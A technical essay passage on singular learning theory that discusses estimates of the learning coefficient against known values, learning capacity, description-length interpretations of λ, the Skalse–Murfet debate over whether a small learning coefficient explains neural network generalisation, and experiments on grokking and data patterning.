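Vaintrob replied that the paper doesn't bear on the objection because it simplifies the training signal but not the geometry. The zero function supports this reply. That function contains no patterns to leave out, yet the slope still changes with n, because the modes in Vaintrob's argument belong to the functions the network can produce.

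### Estimates against known values

If an estimate disagrees with theory, either the sampler has failed or the slope at that scale differs from λ. Telling these apart requires models where λ is known. *From Global to Local* uses deep linear networks for this, as do Lau and colleagues, because Aoyagi's formula gives the learning coefficient of such a network at any size.

Lau and colleagues compared estimates of the learning coefficient with theoretical values for 545 randomly built deep linear networks, which had from about a thousand to a hundred million weights. In about half of the networks, they reduced a weight matrix to a random rank, which makes the optimum more singular. For each network, they generated 100,000 or a million data points and ran a sampler that takes small gradient steps on random batches and adds noise. They kept only the last tenth of its 10,000 to 50,000 steps. The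 estimates closely followed the theoretical values at all network sizes, both at the true weights and at weights found by training.

The formula gives the global coefficient, while the sampler measures the local one at a particular optimum. Lau and colleagues did not expect the two to differ much but could not rule it out, and Muta and Imaizumi's rank-1 example shows that they can.

The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler doesn't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. Even a slow upward drift in the sampled loss can mean a serious underestimate. Steps that are too large make the estimate too high or the sampler diverge. Lau and colleagues chose the settings separately for each range of network sizes.

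The test was also favourable because the inputs ranged from −10 to 10 and the weights had a variance of about 1, which made the loss steep in the directions that changed the output. With t in the thousands and γ = 1, most of those directions would count in full. The experiment is good evidence that the sampler can recover λ when the slope has reached its limit, but it doesn't show whether the slope has done so in a transformer or an image classifier. Lau and colleagues had no true value of λ for the image classifier ResNet18, and they used the estimates only to rank networks trained in different ways.

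In a smaller study, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000 to datasets of 500 points, with ten runs for each degree, and estimated the local coefficient after training. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients and is a regular model, so λ should be (d+1)/2, though Lakkapragada uses d/2. The estimates were clearly lower, and lowest when the inputs came from the narrowest interval, [−0.5, 0.5].

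The slope at a scale explains this better than Lakkapragada's claim that different polynomials can agree on a restricted interval. That would make the model singular, but two polynomials that agree on any interval, however short, have the same coefficients. On [−1,1], the powers of x are nearly redundant, so some combinations of coefficients hardly affect the output. For degree 4 with uniform inputs and unit noise, the Hessian's eigenvalues are about 1.17, 0.46, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.003. With n = 500, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, t is about 80, and summing ½ · th/(th + γ) over the five eigenvalues h gives 1.8, compared with the true λ of 2.5.

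The shortfall grows with the degree because the smallest eigenvalues shrink rapidly. Narrowing the interval increases it further, since halving the range of x divides the contribution of x^k to the squared output by 4^k, about a trillion for k = 20. Above degree 499, many different polynomials give identical values at all 500 data points. The sample loss, which the estimator uses, then has at most 500 curved directions, so the estimate can't exceed 250 even though λ goes up to 500.5.

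Lakkapragada's second test came closer to theory. It used linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of r units, for which λ = 100r − 0.5r² when the target has rank r. The curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.43r². These coefficients are about 13% and 14% too small, so the estimates had the right shape but were too low. It isn't clear from the published settings whether the sampler or the finite scale caused this.

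Models whose evidence can be computed exactly don't need a sampler. Rao proposes singular linear models of this kind as a finite-sample benchmark and confirms in them that BIC's leading error is the one λ predicts.

### Learning capacity

Some researchers have treated the finite-sample quantity as interesting in its own right. LaMont and Wiggins, in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017), borrowed the idea of heat capacity, which measures how fast a physical system's energy rises with temperature. If N is the sample size and U(N) is the expected loss on new data, their learning capacity is

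C(N) = −N² dU/dN.

If U(N) = L(w0) + λ/N, then C(N) = λ at every N. (They write the limit as half an "effective complexity", which they call Watanabe's learning coefficient. In the terms used here, that complexity is 2λ.)

When the exponent uses the population loss K, the free-energy slope is the mean of NK under the density e^(−NK)φ, and the capacity is the variance of NK under the same density. For a pure power law, both equal λ. In general, the capacity equals the slope minus the rate at which the slope changes with log N, so it is lower than the slope while the slope is rising.

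Lau and colleagues describe learning capacity as "a finite-n version of the learning coefficient". Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) measured it in *Learning Capacity*. For each sample size N, they trained 100 networks from different starting points on different subsets of the data, and averaged the loss on held-out data. Differentiating these noisy averages directly would magnify the errors, so they fitted a smooth S-shaped curve for the capacity C as a function of log N.

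| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

These values are for the largest sample size, 50,000 images or two million words, and range from about 0.1% to 2% of the number of weights. For most of the networks, the curve flattened at small and large N and rose steeply in between, but for AllCNN and the LSTM it was still rising at the largest N.

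Chen and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that their procedure can calculate the real log canonical threshold. A flat stretch between two sample sizes may not be the final one. For w⁴ + 0.01w², for example, the slope is near ¼ at large tolerances but not at small ones. An S-shaped curve also levels off by construction, whatever the network would do with more data. The test losses came from networks trained by gradient descent, whereas the theorem concerns averages over a Bayesian posterior. When Chen and colleagues used a posterior sampler instead, they got much higher capacities.

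Their experiments with artificial data show more directly what a finite sample misses. They gave one architecture 200 inputs, with the variance of input i proportional to e^(−κi), and labeled the data with a random network. With 50,000 samples, the capacity was 1,117 for κ = 0.1, 870 for κ = 1, 112 for κ = 10 and 70 for κ = 20. All 200 inputs vary in every case, but at κ = 20 the second input has only about two billionths of the variance of the first, so 50,000 samples provide almost no information about the weights attached to it.

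## What does it mean to read the learning coefficient as bits?

A finite sample determines a network's weights only to a certain tolerance, and we can count the bits needed to describe the weights to that tolerance. In this reading, the learning coefficient λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve a tolerance that is already small. This follows directly from the volume law, but people easily confuse the bits per halving with the total length of a description.

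### The cost of naming a region

Suppose a sender wants to give a receiver some weights in a ball around w* whose excess loss is at most ε. They agree beforehand on a long list of random points in the ball, and the sender transmits the position of the first point that meets this threshold. If the points that meet it fill a fraction f of the ball's volume, that position is typically around 1/f, and writing it down takes about log2(1/f) bits. Lau and colleagues accordingly measure the complexity of the low-loss region as −log2 f.

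If this share is cε^λ, the cost is

λ log2(1/ε) − log2 c.

For λ = 10 and ε = 10⁻³, the term λ log₂(1/ε) is 99.7 bits. With K = |w|² on the unit ball in 20 dimensions, c = 1, so the total is also 99.7 bits. With K = 100|w|², the low-loss region has a tenth of the radius and the total rises to 166 bits. In both cases, halving ε adds exactly 10 bits, because the term with c does not depend on ε.

The base of the logarithm cancels too, so a λ of 10 also means ten more decimal digits of description for each further decimal digit of accuracy in the loss. A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* described λ as "bits of specification per bit of loss", which makes it a ratio rather than an amount of information.

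For the cross K = a²b², halving the tolerance always adds less than λ = ½ bit. The low-loss region fills a share √ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε) of the square [−1,1]². At ε = 10⁻⁴ this share is 0.0561, which takes 4.16 bits to specify, and at half that tolerance it is 0.0421, which takes 4.57 bits, so the halving adds 0.41 bits. In general, the number of bits a halving adds is the average of the slope at a scale over that halving, so it can take as long to reach λ as the slope does.

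### Three costs for one coin

A coin has only two outcomes, which makes the different bit counts easy to compare. Let w be the probability of heads, with a uniform prior on [0,1]. The coin is in fact fair, and 1,000 tosses give 500 heads.

- **Locating the parameter.** The values with K(w) ≤ 0.001 form an interval of length 0.0447. Naming it costs 4.48 bits.
- **Halving the tolerance.** This costs another 0.50 bits, which is λ.
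- **Encoding the data.** The free energy is 696.4 nats, or 1,004.66 bits.

The free energy is a code length because every probability distribution has a matching code, as Grünwald and Roos explain in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019). That code gives an outcome with probability p a message of −log2 p bits, apart from rounding. A receiver could reconstruct every toss in order from the 1,004.66 bits.

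A sender who knew that the coin was fair would need 1,000 bits. The other 4.66 bits are needed because the sender doesn't know w. They are close to the 4.48 bits for locating w because the λ log n term in the free energy is, up to a constant, the information needed to locate the parameter at a tolerance of 1/n.

The units cause some confusion because free energies are usually given in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For λ = 10 and a million samples, λ log n is 138 nats, or 199 bits, while halving the loss tolerance still takes 10 more bits.

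### Why a regular parameter costs ½ log n

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, favours the model that gives the shortest description of the data. Its oldest form uses a two-part code, in which the sender transmits a parameter value and then the data, encoded with the distribution that this value defines. Since a real number can have infinitely many digits, the sender and receiver must first agree on a grid of allowed values.

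*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* compares two grids. The first has a codeword for every frequency that n observations could produce. For 1,000 tosses there are 1,001 such frequencies, which take 10 bits to tell apart. But 1,000 tosses don't determine w that precisely. The second grid has a coarser spacing of 1/√n, which gives about √1,000 ≈ 32 values and takes only 5 bits. Near w = ½, rounding w by δ lengthens the encoded data by about 2nδ² nats. Since δ is at most half the grid spacing, rounding to the second grid adds at most about half a nat, or 0.7 bits.

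So each parameter takes log2 √n = ½ log2 n bits, and d parameters take (d/2) log2 n. The volume of an ellipsoid gives the same d/2.

The Bayesian code avoids the grid by averaging over w. For regular models, Grünwald and Roos give its length beyond that of the best-fitting parameter ŵ as

(d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det I(ŵ) − log φ(ŵ),

plus an error that vanishes as n grows, where I is the Fisher information and φ the prior density. For the coin, I = 4 and φ = 1, and the formula gives 4.66 bits, in agreement with the exact calculation. Grünwald and Roos describe several other codes with the same (d/2) log n but different constants.

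### A two-part code for singular models

In a singular model, giving each point on a grid over the weights its own codeword is wasteful, because many grid points give almost the same distribution. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* by assigning codewords to distributions instead of weights.

1. Choose a finite list of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of ε from one on the list.
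2. Give each listed distribution a codeword of length log(V_total/V), where V is the volume of weights whose distributions are within ε of it.
3. Find the distribution that fits the data best, round it to the nearest one on the list, and send its codeword followed by the encoded data.

A distribution that many weights can produce therefore gets a short codeword. (The volumes overlap, so the codewords need to be slightly longer than this, but a well-spaced list keeps the extra length bounded.)

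If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, rounding lengthens the encoded data by only a bounded amount, and the volume law gives the length of the codeword. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the whole message is longer than one from a sender who knows the true distribution. The difference is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, as in the free energy, plus a term that stays bounded in probability.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, that there are finitely many outcomes, each with a probability above some fixed positive level, and that the samples are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the last assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for language. They suggest treating each chunk of text as one sample, which fits how pretraining feeds text to a model but not how people write it.

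The code also explains why more data can justify a more complex solution. Suppose one minimum has a loss 0.01 nats per sample lower than another but a local coefficient higher by 50. With n samples, the more complex minimum takes 50 log n more nats to describe but shortens the encoding of the data by 0.01n nats. If we ignore the constants, the simpler minimum gives the shorter message up to about 54,500 samples, and the more complex one does after that.

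### Compressing trained language models

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether networks with a higher estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) are harder to compress. Their argument for expecting this is informal. If we round d weights to a grid with spacing h, each grid cell has volume h^d. Requiring this to be no larger than V(ε), and dropping constants, gives a budget of

(λ/d) log2(1/ε)

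bits per weight. But a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the low-loss region. For K = w1² in a model with two weights, the formula allows ¼ log2(1/ε) bits per weight, while rounding w1 accurately enough takes ½ log2(1/ε). The low-loss region is a long strip, and a square cell of the same area sticks out of it.

Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at various points between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each saved model, they estimated the LLC and found how far they could compress the weights before the loss rose by 0.5.

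| Compression method | Does a higher LLC go with harder compression? | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to evenly spaced values, with the range chosen to minimise the loss | Yes, with linear fits of R² ≥ 0.98 | The fits leave out some checkpoints |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Yes | The linear fits are worse |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly | The relation goes flat late in training for the largest model |
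| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly | |
| Adding equal noise to every weight | No simple pattern | The changing size of the weights probably interferes |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Not compared | The loss curves were too irregular |

The main result, in the first row, is that the number of grid intervals needed rose almost linearly with the LLC estimate over much of training. However, both quantities rise during training, so their correlation within a run is weaker evidence than an R² of 0.98 suggests. Urdshals and colleagues report similar curves when they plot the number of intervals against training steps instead.

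The result also doesn't confirm the formula, which makes the *logarithm* of the number of intervals proportional to λ. At ε = 0.5, log2(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. The LLC estimates were in the hundreds. With an estimate of 500 and 6.9 billion weights, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. But even the coarsest usable grid in the experiment has three values, and storing one of three values takes 1.6 bits. Nearly all of the measured bits per weight must therefore come from the constants that the formula drops.

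A simpler explanation for the correlation is that both measurements disturb the weights and record how much the loss rises. In a quadratic bowl, rounding with spacing h raises the loss by about h²/24 times the sum of the curvatures. The LLC estimator used nβ = 30 and a pull of γ = 300 towards the trained weights, so each direction with curvature well below γ/(nβ) = 10 adds about a twentieth of that curvature to the estimate. A network with steeper directions would then have a higher LLC estimate and need finer rounding, even if its loss had no singularity.

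The estimates also use a much coarser loss scale than the compression tests. By the estimator's formula, an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the sampled weights average a loss 3.3 above that of the trained weights, while the compression tests allow an increase of 0.5. Urdshals and colleagues list the size of their estimates under "Unrealistic values for large networks" and use them only to compare checkpoints of the same model. The experiments are encouraging for that purpose, since an independent measurement that takes little compute mostly puts the checkpoints in the same order as compression does.

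### Compressed files

λ bits is not the size of a compressed network, because a file has a total size and λ is a rate. The size also depends on the compression method. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, each between −1 and 1, and K = w1². Then λ = ½, and naming the low-loss region at ε = 10⁻⁶ costs 10 bits. A program that rounds every weight to the precision that w1 needs will store 10,000 bits, of which 9,990 describe weights that have no effect.

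Real compression methods have the same problem. *Requential Coding* (2026) points out that codes based on rounding trained weights grow in proportion to the size of the model, however much the model has learned. It proposes instead describing a substitute dataset that takes few bits to encode, from which the receiver can train a network that imitates the original. The length of this description is roughly the divergence between the two networks, added up over training. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses another code, based on how likely the training algorithm is to produce the weights. The same network can have a different description length under each of these codes while λ stays the same.

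### Shortest programs

λ is also different from the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Up to a constant, that length depends only on the function, while λ also depends on how the model represents the function. For example, when the true mean is zero, halving the tolerance adds ½ bit in the normal model with mean w but only ¼ bit in the model with mean w².

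Murfet made this distinction in a reply to Skalse, describing the local coefficient as a measure of the bits needed for "incrementally refining an almost true parameter", whereas Kolmogorov complexity measures the bits needed to specify a machine from scratch.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, study the Solomonoff distribution, which gives a binary string the probability that a universal computer will output it when fed random bits. Minus the logarithm of this probability is an idealised code length that takes every possible program into account. They prove that, for any model that meets certain computability requirements, this code length is at most the free energy plus a constant. Under the conditions of the free-energy theorem, λ is therefore the coefficient of log n in this bound. The length of the program that describes the model is part of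 the constant, not λ.

Their proof constructs a single program that draws weights from the prior and generates data from them, reading more digits of each weight as the data get longer. By sample n it has read about 2 log2 n bits for each weight. But the bound includes at most ½ log2 n bits per weight, and less in singular models, because many settings of those bits give nearly the same probability to the data, and the Solomonoff distribution sums over all of them.

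The bound can also be far from tight. A program that copies its random input to its output generates fair coin tosses, so the code length for n tosses is at most n bits plus a constant. There is no log n term, whatever λ a particular model of the coin has.

Program length and λ can even move in opposite directions. In *Programs as Singularities* (2025), Murfet and Troiani treat the code of a Turing machine as a point in a space of noisy machines and study the local coefficient at that point. Error correction usually makes a program longer, but they show that if a machine corrects errors as it runs, many low-order terms in the expansion of the loss vanish, which limits how large the coefficient can be.

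## Does a small learning coefficient explain good generalisation?

Error correction can make a program longer and still keep its λ small, so a small λ does not guarantee a simple function. Yet a popular account of why neural networks generalise, meaning that they predict well on data outside the training set, assumes that it does. The researcher Jesse Hoogland condensed this account into a chain in the post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, and a commenter quotes it under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*:

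Complex Singularities ⟺ Fewer Parameters ⟺ Simpler Functions ⟺ Better Generalization

The first link holds if "a more complex singularity" means a smaller λ and "the number of parameters" means 2λ. The second link holds in some models and fails in others, and the third depends on the data. Another argument connects λ to generalisation through the free energy and the λ/n law for Bayesian prediction error, and it doesn't depend on simple functions. Theorems support this argument, but their conclusion is weaker than the chain suggests.

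### Loss against λ

Suppose a Bayesian posterior has to choose between two regions of parameter space, A and B, each around its own minimum. Write ΔL for A's loss minus B's, and Δλ for the same difference in local coefficients. If we ignore the constants and the log log n terms, the difference in free energy is

F_A − F_B ≈ nΔL + Δλ log n,

and the posterior favours the region with the lower free energy. If the losses are equal, the region with the smaller λ wins, which *Patterning* calls internal model selection.

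If A has the smaller λ but a higher loss, which one has the lower free energy depends on n. With ΔL = 0.001 and Δλ = −5, A's is lower until n is about 54,500. This crossover is the same as in the earlier code-length example because both gaps are a tenth as large. A's advantage is greatest at n = 5,000, where it is 37.6 nats, or odds of about 10¹⁶ to 1. At n = 100,000, B's free energy is lower by 42 nats.

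The crossover is only approximate. If the constants favoured A by another 20 nats, it would move to about 76,000. It also varies with the data drawn. If B matches the truth exactly, the noise in the loss difference is about 10 nats near the crossover, enough to move it by roughly 11,000 samples in either direction.

The region that the posterior favours is not always the one that predicts better. Applying the λ/n law to each region separately, A's expected loss exceeds B's by

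0.001 − 5/n.

So A predicts better only up to n = 5,000. Between 5,000 and 54,500 samples, the posterior gives A more weight although B would predict better. At n = 20,000, A's expected loss is 0.00075 higher than B's. The posterior switches to B later because the free energy adds up the prediction losses from the first sample onwards, and B's were higher at the start.

Also, the loss at the minimum can be high even when λ is small. A model that predicts the same number for every input has one parameter and λ = ½, but its predictions can be useless. The λ/n term measures only the extra error from not knowing the best parameters.

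### Skalse's objection

Skalse starts from a comparison. A neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually generalises well. We would expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to generalise badly. (A commenter replied that adding higher powers often improves polynomial regression too, once there are more coefficients than data points.)

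Redundant parameters don't explain the difference. A network that has learned the digits can usually also fit the same training images plus test images with random labels, so it can represent functions that fit the training set but fail on the test set. Levine cites a theorem that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions, which is 100,784 parameters for 50,000 images of 784 pixels each.

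Something must therefore make networks prefer the functions that generalise. Skalse's argument that singular learning theory does not identify it runs as follows.

1. With limited data, generalisation depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning which functions it prefers among those that fit.
2. For a Bayesian learner, the prior over parameters and the map from parameters to functions determine this bias.
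3. The theory abstracts from both.
4. So it cannot explain why neural networks generalise.

Skalse calls the theorem on prediction error "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". It shows that the error is small relative to the learner's own assumptions, but not that those assumptions suit the problems people care about. Skalse also doesn't find the limit of infinite data interesting, since classical theory already guarantees good generalisation there. A commenter objected that the classical bounds are far too loose for real networks, and Skalse agreed that they don't settle how well networks generalise from limited data.

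The third step is too strong as stated. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* points out that λ does depend on the map from parameters to distributions, as well as on the true distribution and the prior. This is correct, and every calculation of λ starts from a particular map. The prior matters less, because any prior that is positive and bounded near the optimal set gives the same λ.

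But Skalse's objection still holds in one form. The general theorems apply to every map that meets their conditions, including maps that favour bad functions, so we have to calculate λ for neural networks to learn anything about them in particular.

### The polynomial example

Skalse illustrates the objection with a model that has 15 parameters and represents polynomials of degree up to four. Each of the five coefficients is a product of a different number of parameters, from one to five. The only training point is (1,1), which the polynomials 1, x² and x⁴ all fit.

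Skalse argues that λ is smaller at x⁴ than at simpler solutions such as x², because the parameters can move in more directions without changing the function. The learner would then prefer the more complex polynomial. Skalse corrected the example after comments, changing the data point from (0,0) and reversing the assignment of parameters to coefficients.

Murfet replied in the comments that it wasn't clear which solution had the smaller learning coefficient λ. In fact, all of them have the same one. If the data cover enough inputs to determine all five coefficients, K is equivalent to the sum of the squared errors in those coefficients. Each of the five has its own parameters, so their contributions to λ add.

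- If the target value of a coefficient is not zero, the contribution is ½, with multiplicity 1.
- If the target value is zero and the coefficient is a product of j parameters, the contribution is still ½, but with multiplicity j.

So λ = 5/2 for every polynomial in the model. If the data consist only of the point (1,1), K is the square of one expression, the sum of the coefficients minus 1. That expression has a nonzero derivative at every solution, so λ = ½ at all of them.

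The number of free directions is also the same, since the optimal set has dimension 10 for every target when all five coefficients are determined. The targets differ in how many pieces of this set cross, which affects only the multiplicity m.

| Target | m if x⁴ uses one parameter and the constant uses five | m if x⁴ uses five and the constant uses one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 11 |
| x² | 9 | 9 |
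| x⁴ | 11 | 7 |

The volume of parameters that give a polynomial to within ε is of order ε^(5/2) (log 1/ε)^(m−1). With the first assignment, x⁴ therefore has more volume than x², by a factor of order (log 1/ε)². The complex solution can thus have more volume in Skalse's model, but the difference comes from the logarithmic factor, since λ is the same for both polynomials.

### Murfet's reply

Murfet did not rest the reply on the coefficients. Some model surely exists in which the simpler function has the larger λ, Murfet wrote, so the question is what follows. The reply separates two puzzles about generalisation:

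- **The general one:** how can models with more parameters than data points generalise at all, when criteria such as BIC penalise every parameter?
- **The specific one:** why do neural networks, out of all such models, generalise well in practice?

Murfet considers the first puzzle nearly solved, because the penalty is λ log n and λ can be far below d/2. The remaining questions are whether the large-n limit applies, how Bayesian error relates to a trained network's test error, and whether relatively finite variance holds.

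On the second puzzle, Murfet largely agreed with Skalse. The theory's results about specific networks covered little more than tanh networks, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear ones, and gave no deep reason why networks do well on natural data. But Murfet thought the theory reduces the problem. A single parameter drawn from the posterior has an expected loss of about L0 + (λ + ν)/n, so the puzzle becomes why the optimal loss L0, the learning coefficient λ and the singular fluctuation ν are all small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction was not trivial, but expected more from studying the map from parameters to functions.

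Murfet also conceded that the popular posts had misled people, and wrote that where they did, they were doing the research "a disservice". Murfet considered Hoogland's chain correct in context, but thought readers could easily conclude that the theory had solved the second puzzle, and had met people who believed this. Carroll, who wrote *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, defended the title as ambiguous and thought that λ and program length would be reasonably correlated in practice. Skalse agreed that they probably are in neural networks, and maintained only that the theorems don't prove it.

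### One simple function, one random function

Lau and colleagues later accepted the central point in their paper on the local learning coefficient (LLC). They write that a bias towards a low LLC cannot by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions, and credit Skalse with noticing that such an explanation would be circular. They also give a cleaner example than the polynomial. Let f1 be a simple function, such as the identity, and f2 a random lookup table. The model has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

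f(x,w) = w⁸ f1(x) + (1 − w⁸) f2(x).

The model computes f1 at w = 1 and f2 at w = 0. The Kolmogorov complexity is small for f1 and large for f2.

If the truth is f1, the model's error is (1 − w⁸)(f2 − f1). K is then proportional to (1 − w⁸)², which is approximately 64(1 − w)² near w = 1, so λ = ½. If the truth is f2, K is proportional to w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. When the constant of proportionality is 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, about 0.13% of the interval is within tolerance of f1 and 56% is within tolerance of f2.

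By the λ/n law, the expected excess error is 1/(2n) if the true function is the simple one, f1, and 1/(16n) if it is the random table, f2. The model therefore learns the random table more efficiently, but the two values of λ belong to different learning problems. When the data come from f1, f2 has a higher loss, and the term nΔL soon outweighs any difference in λ as n grows, so the model still learns f1.

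The preference for f2 matters when f1 and f2 agree on every training input but differ elsewhere. The likelihood then doesn't depend on w, so the posterior equals the prior. With a uniform prior, the average of w⁸ is 1/9, so the learner's average prediction on the other inputs gives f1 a weight of 1/9 and f2 a weight of 8/9.

A different parametrisation reverses the order. In the model

f(x,u) = (1 − u⁸) f1(x) + u⁸ f2(x),

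f1 has λ = 1/16 and f2 has λ = ½. If we use v = w⁸ itself as the parameter, with a uniform prior, both have λ = ½. All three models contain exactly the same functions. A learning coefficient therefore belongs to a parameter in a model, together with a true distribution, and not to a function. Skalse puts this bluntly: "It is a type error to describe a function as having low RLCT."

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on a choice, that of the universal machine the programs are written for. But changing the machine changes every function's complexity by at most a fixed constant, so a function with a very long shortest program can't become simple. No similar bound keeps f1 and f2 in the same order when they are ranked by λ. One commenter conjectured a comparable result for λ across different models, but Skalse pointed out that the conjecture as stated was trivial.

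### Why neural networks might be different

Lau and colleagues call their example contrived. Its weights blend two ready-made functions, whereas the weights of a real network seem to act more like the source code of a program. λ might therefore track the complexity of the function in some broad class of networks, but Lau and colleagues leave this for future work.

There are some reasons to expect a small learning coefficient to explain good generalisation. In linear networks, λ rises with the rank of the target map. A commenter under Skalse's post described a similar effect in ReLU networks with one input, whose output is a chain of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the kink between them disappears from the function, but the weights that place it remain. Changing these weights can now slide the hidden kink along the line, as far as the next visible one, without changing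 the function. The simpler function therefore has a free direction that the more complex function lacks.

Another commenter considered a network of width four that learns from data produced by a network of width three. The spare unit adds free directions, which lowers λ, so data from narrow networks is easier for the wide network to learn. Skalse replied that this argument assumes what it is meant to explain, because the lower λ helps only if narrow networks describe the world well.

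That reply applies to the last step of Hoogland's argument. Simple functions generalise better only if the data come from simple functions. Skalse assumes that data from real problems mostly do, and says that mathematics can't establish this.

Skalse's explanation of generalisation also has a gap. Skalse argues that a network with randomly chosen weights computes a function f with probability roughly 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and that training resembles sampling at random from the weights that fit the data. A commenter pointed out that, up to a constant factor, 2^(−C(f)) is an upper bound on the probability of f for any map from parameters to functions that is simple to describe, including the one for polynomials. No such map can therefore give complex functions a high probability. The distinguishing feature of neural networks must be that they give a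 reasonably high probability to many useful simple functions, and neither explanation accounts for this.

### Test accuracy in ResNet18

Even without a theorem, experiments can test whether λ and generalisation correlate in trained networks. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and varied one training setting at a time, with five random seeds for each value. Learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.2, batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and momentum from 0 to 0.9. They estimated the LLC at regular intervals, keeping the sampler's settings fixed within each set of runs.

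Networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had higher test accuracy and lower LLC estimates. Explicit regularisation, which penalises large weights, was also associated with lower estimates. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not have distinguished the networks that generalised well from those that did not.

These results are correlations, and each setting changed both the accuracy and the estimate, so a low λ need not have caused the better accuracy. Networks within a set also trained for the same number of steps, so those with a higher learning rate got further in training. As a network becomes more confident about images it already classifies correctly, its loss and the curvature of its loss both shrink, and this alone could lower the estimate.

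In the runs with explicit regularisation, the penalty applied during training but not during sampling, so the trained weights were not at a minimum of the loss that the sampler used. If the sampler reaches lower losses nearby, the estimate falls. Lau and colleagues also removed negative estimates and diverging samplers by hand, though they report that this was rarely necessary.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training set early, but its accuracy on unseen examples rises abruptly only much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) explains grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising solution with a lower one.

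Cullen and colleagues study addition modulo a prime p. The network receives two numbers, has H hidden units that square their input, and produces p outputs, one for each possible answer. They derive formulas for λ at both kinds of solution and run their main experiment with p = 53 and H = 1,024.

| Solution | Formula for λ | Value for p = 53, H = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | between p(2p−1)/2 and pH/2 | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
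| Generalising | H(3p−1)/2 | 80,896 |

The formulas give the opposite ordering to the one the explanation predicts, since even the largest λ for the memorising solution is only about a third of the λ for the generalising one. However, the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen while the generalising formula lets every weight vary, so the two do not describe competing regions of one model. In the tanh network that learns zero, freezing the inner weights changed λ from 5.65 to 64.

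The generalising formula also gives too high a value for this task. It sets 2λ to 161,792, the number of independent directions in which the weights can change the network's function. But there are only 53² = 2,809 possible inputs, with 53 outputs each, so the loss depends on 148,877 numbers. Some of the directions the formula counts therefore cannot affect the loss.

Cullen and colleagues describe their formula as a reference value that trained networks may fall below. If only some hidden units are active, H becomes the number of active units. The generalising λ would drop below 27,136 if at most 343 of the 1,024 units were active.

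To test the formula, they trained networks of different sizes and found that the final LLC estimate grew linearly with both p and H. This doesn't single out the generalising formula, because the upper limit for memorising, pH/2, and the number of weights, 3pH, are also linear in both. The size of the estimates can't show which expression is right, because it varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings.

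The training curves are more informative. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen sums increased sharply and accuracy on the training set hardly changed. The estimate used only training data, so it contained information about generalisation that training accuracy did not.

The trace of the Hessian, an ordinary measure that adds up the curvature in all directions, behaved nearly the same way as the LLC estimate. Both peaked before the network generalised and then fell. They diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC estimate kept falling and the trace began to rise. The experiment supports using the LLC to monitor training, but the formulas do not yet explain why the LLC falls.

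### Changing the data to change λ

*Patterning* describes a more direct test, which changes the training data to change λ. Small transformers learn to classify sequences of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training set leaves out sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in a wrong order, so two rules fit it perfectly. The Nested rule accepts only correctly nested sequences, while the Equal-Count rule accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, because only Equal-Count accepts them.

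The researchers measured how individual training examples affected the LLC of networks that followed each rule. They then added two kinds of sequence to the training data and trained 100 new networks on each version.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the missing sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

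The "almost nested" sequences are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. They raised the LLC of Nested networks and hardly affected Equal-Count networks. All 100 new networks learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" sequences were meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count networks, but they lowered it for both kinds of network. They lowered it more for Nested networks, so the LLC of Equal-Count networks still rose relative to that of Nested networks, as intended.

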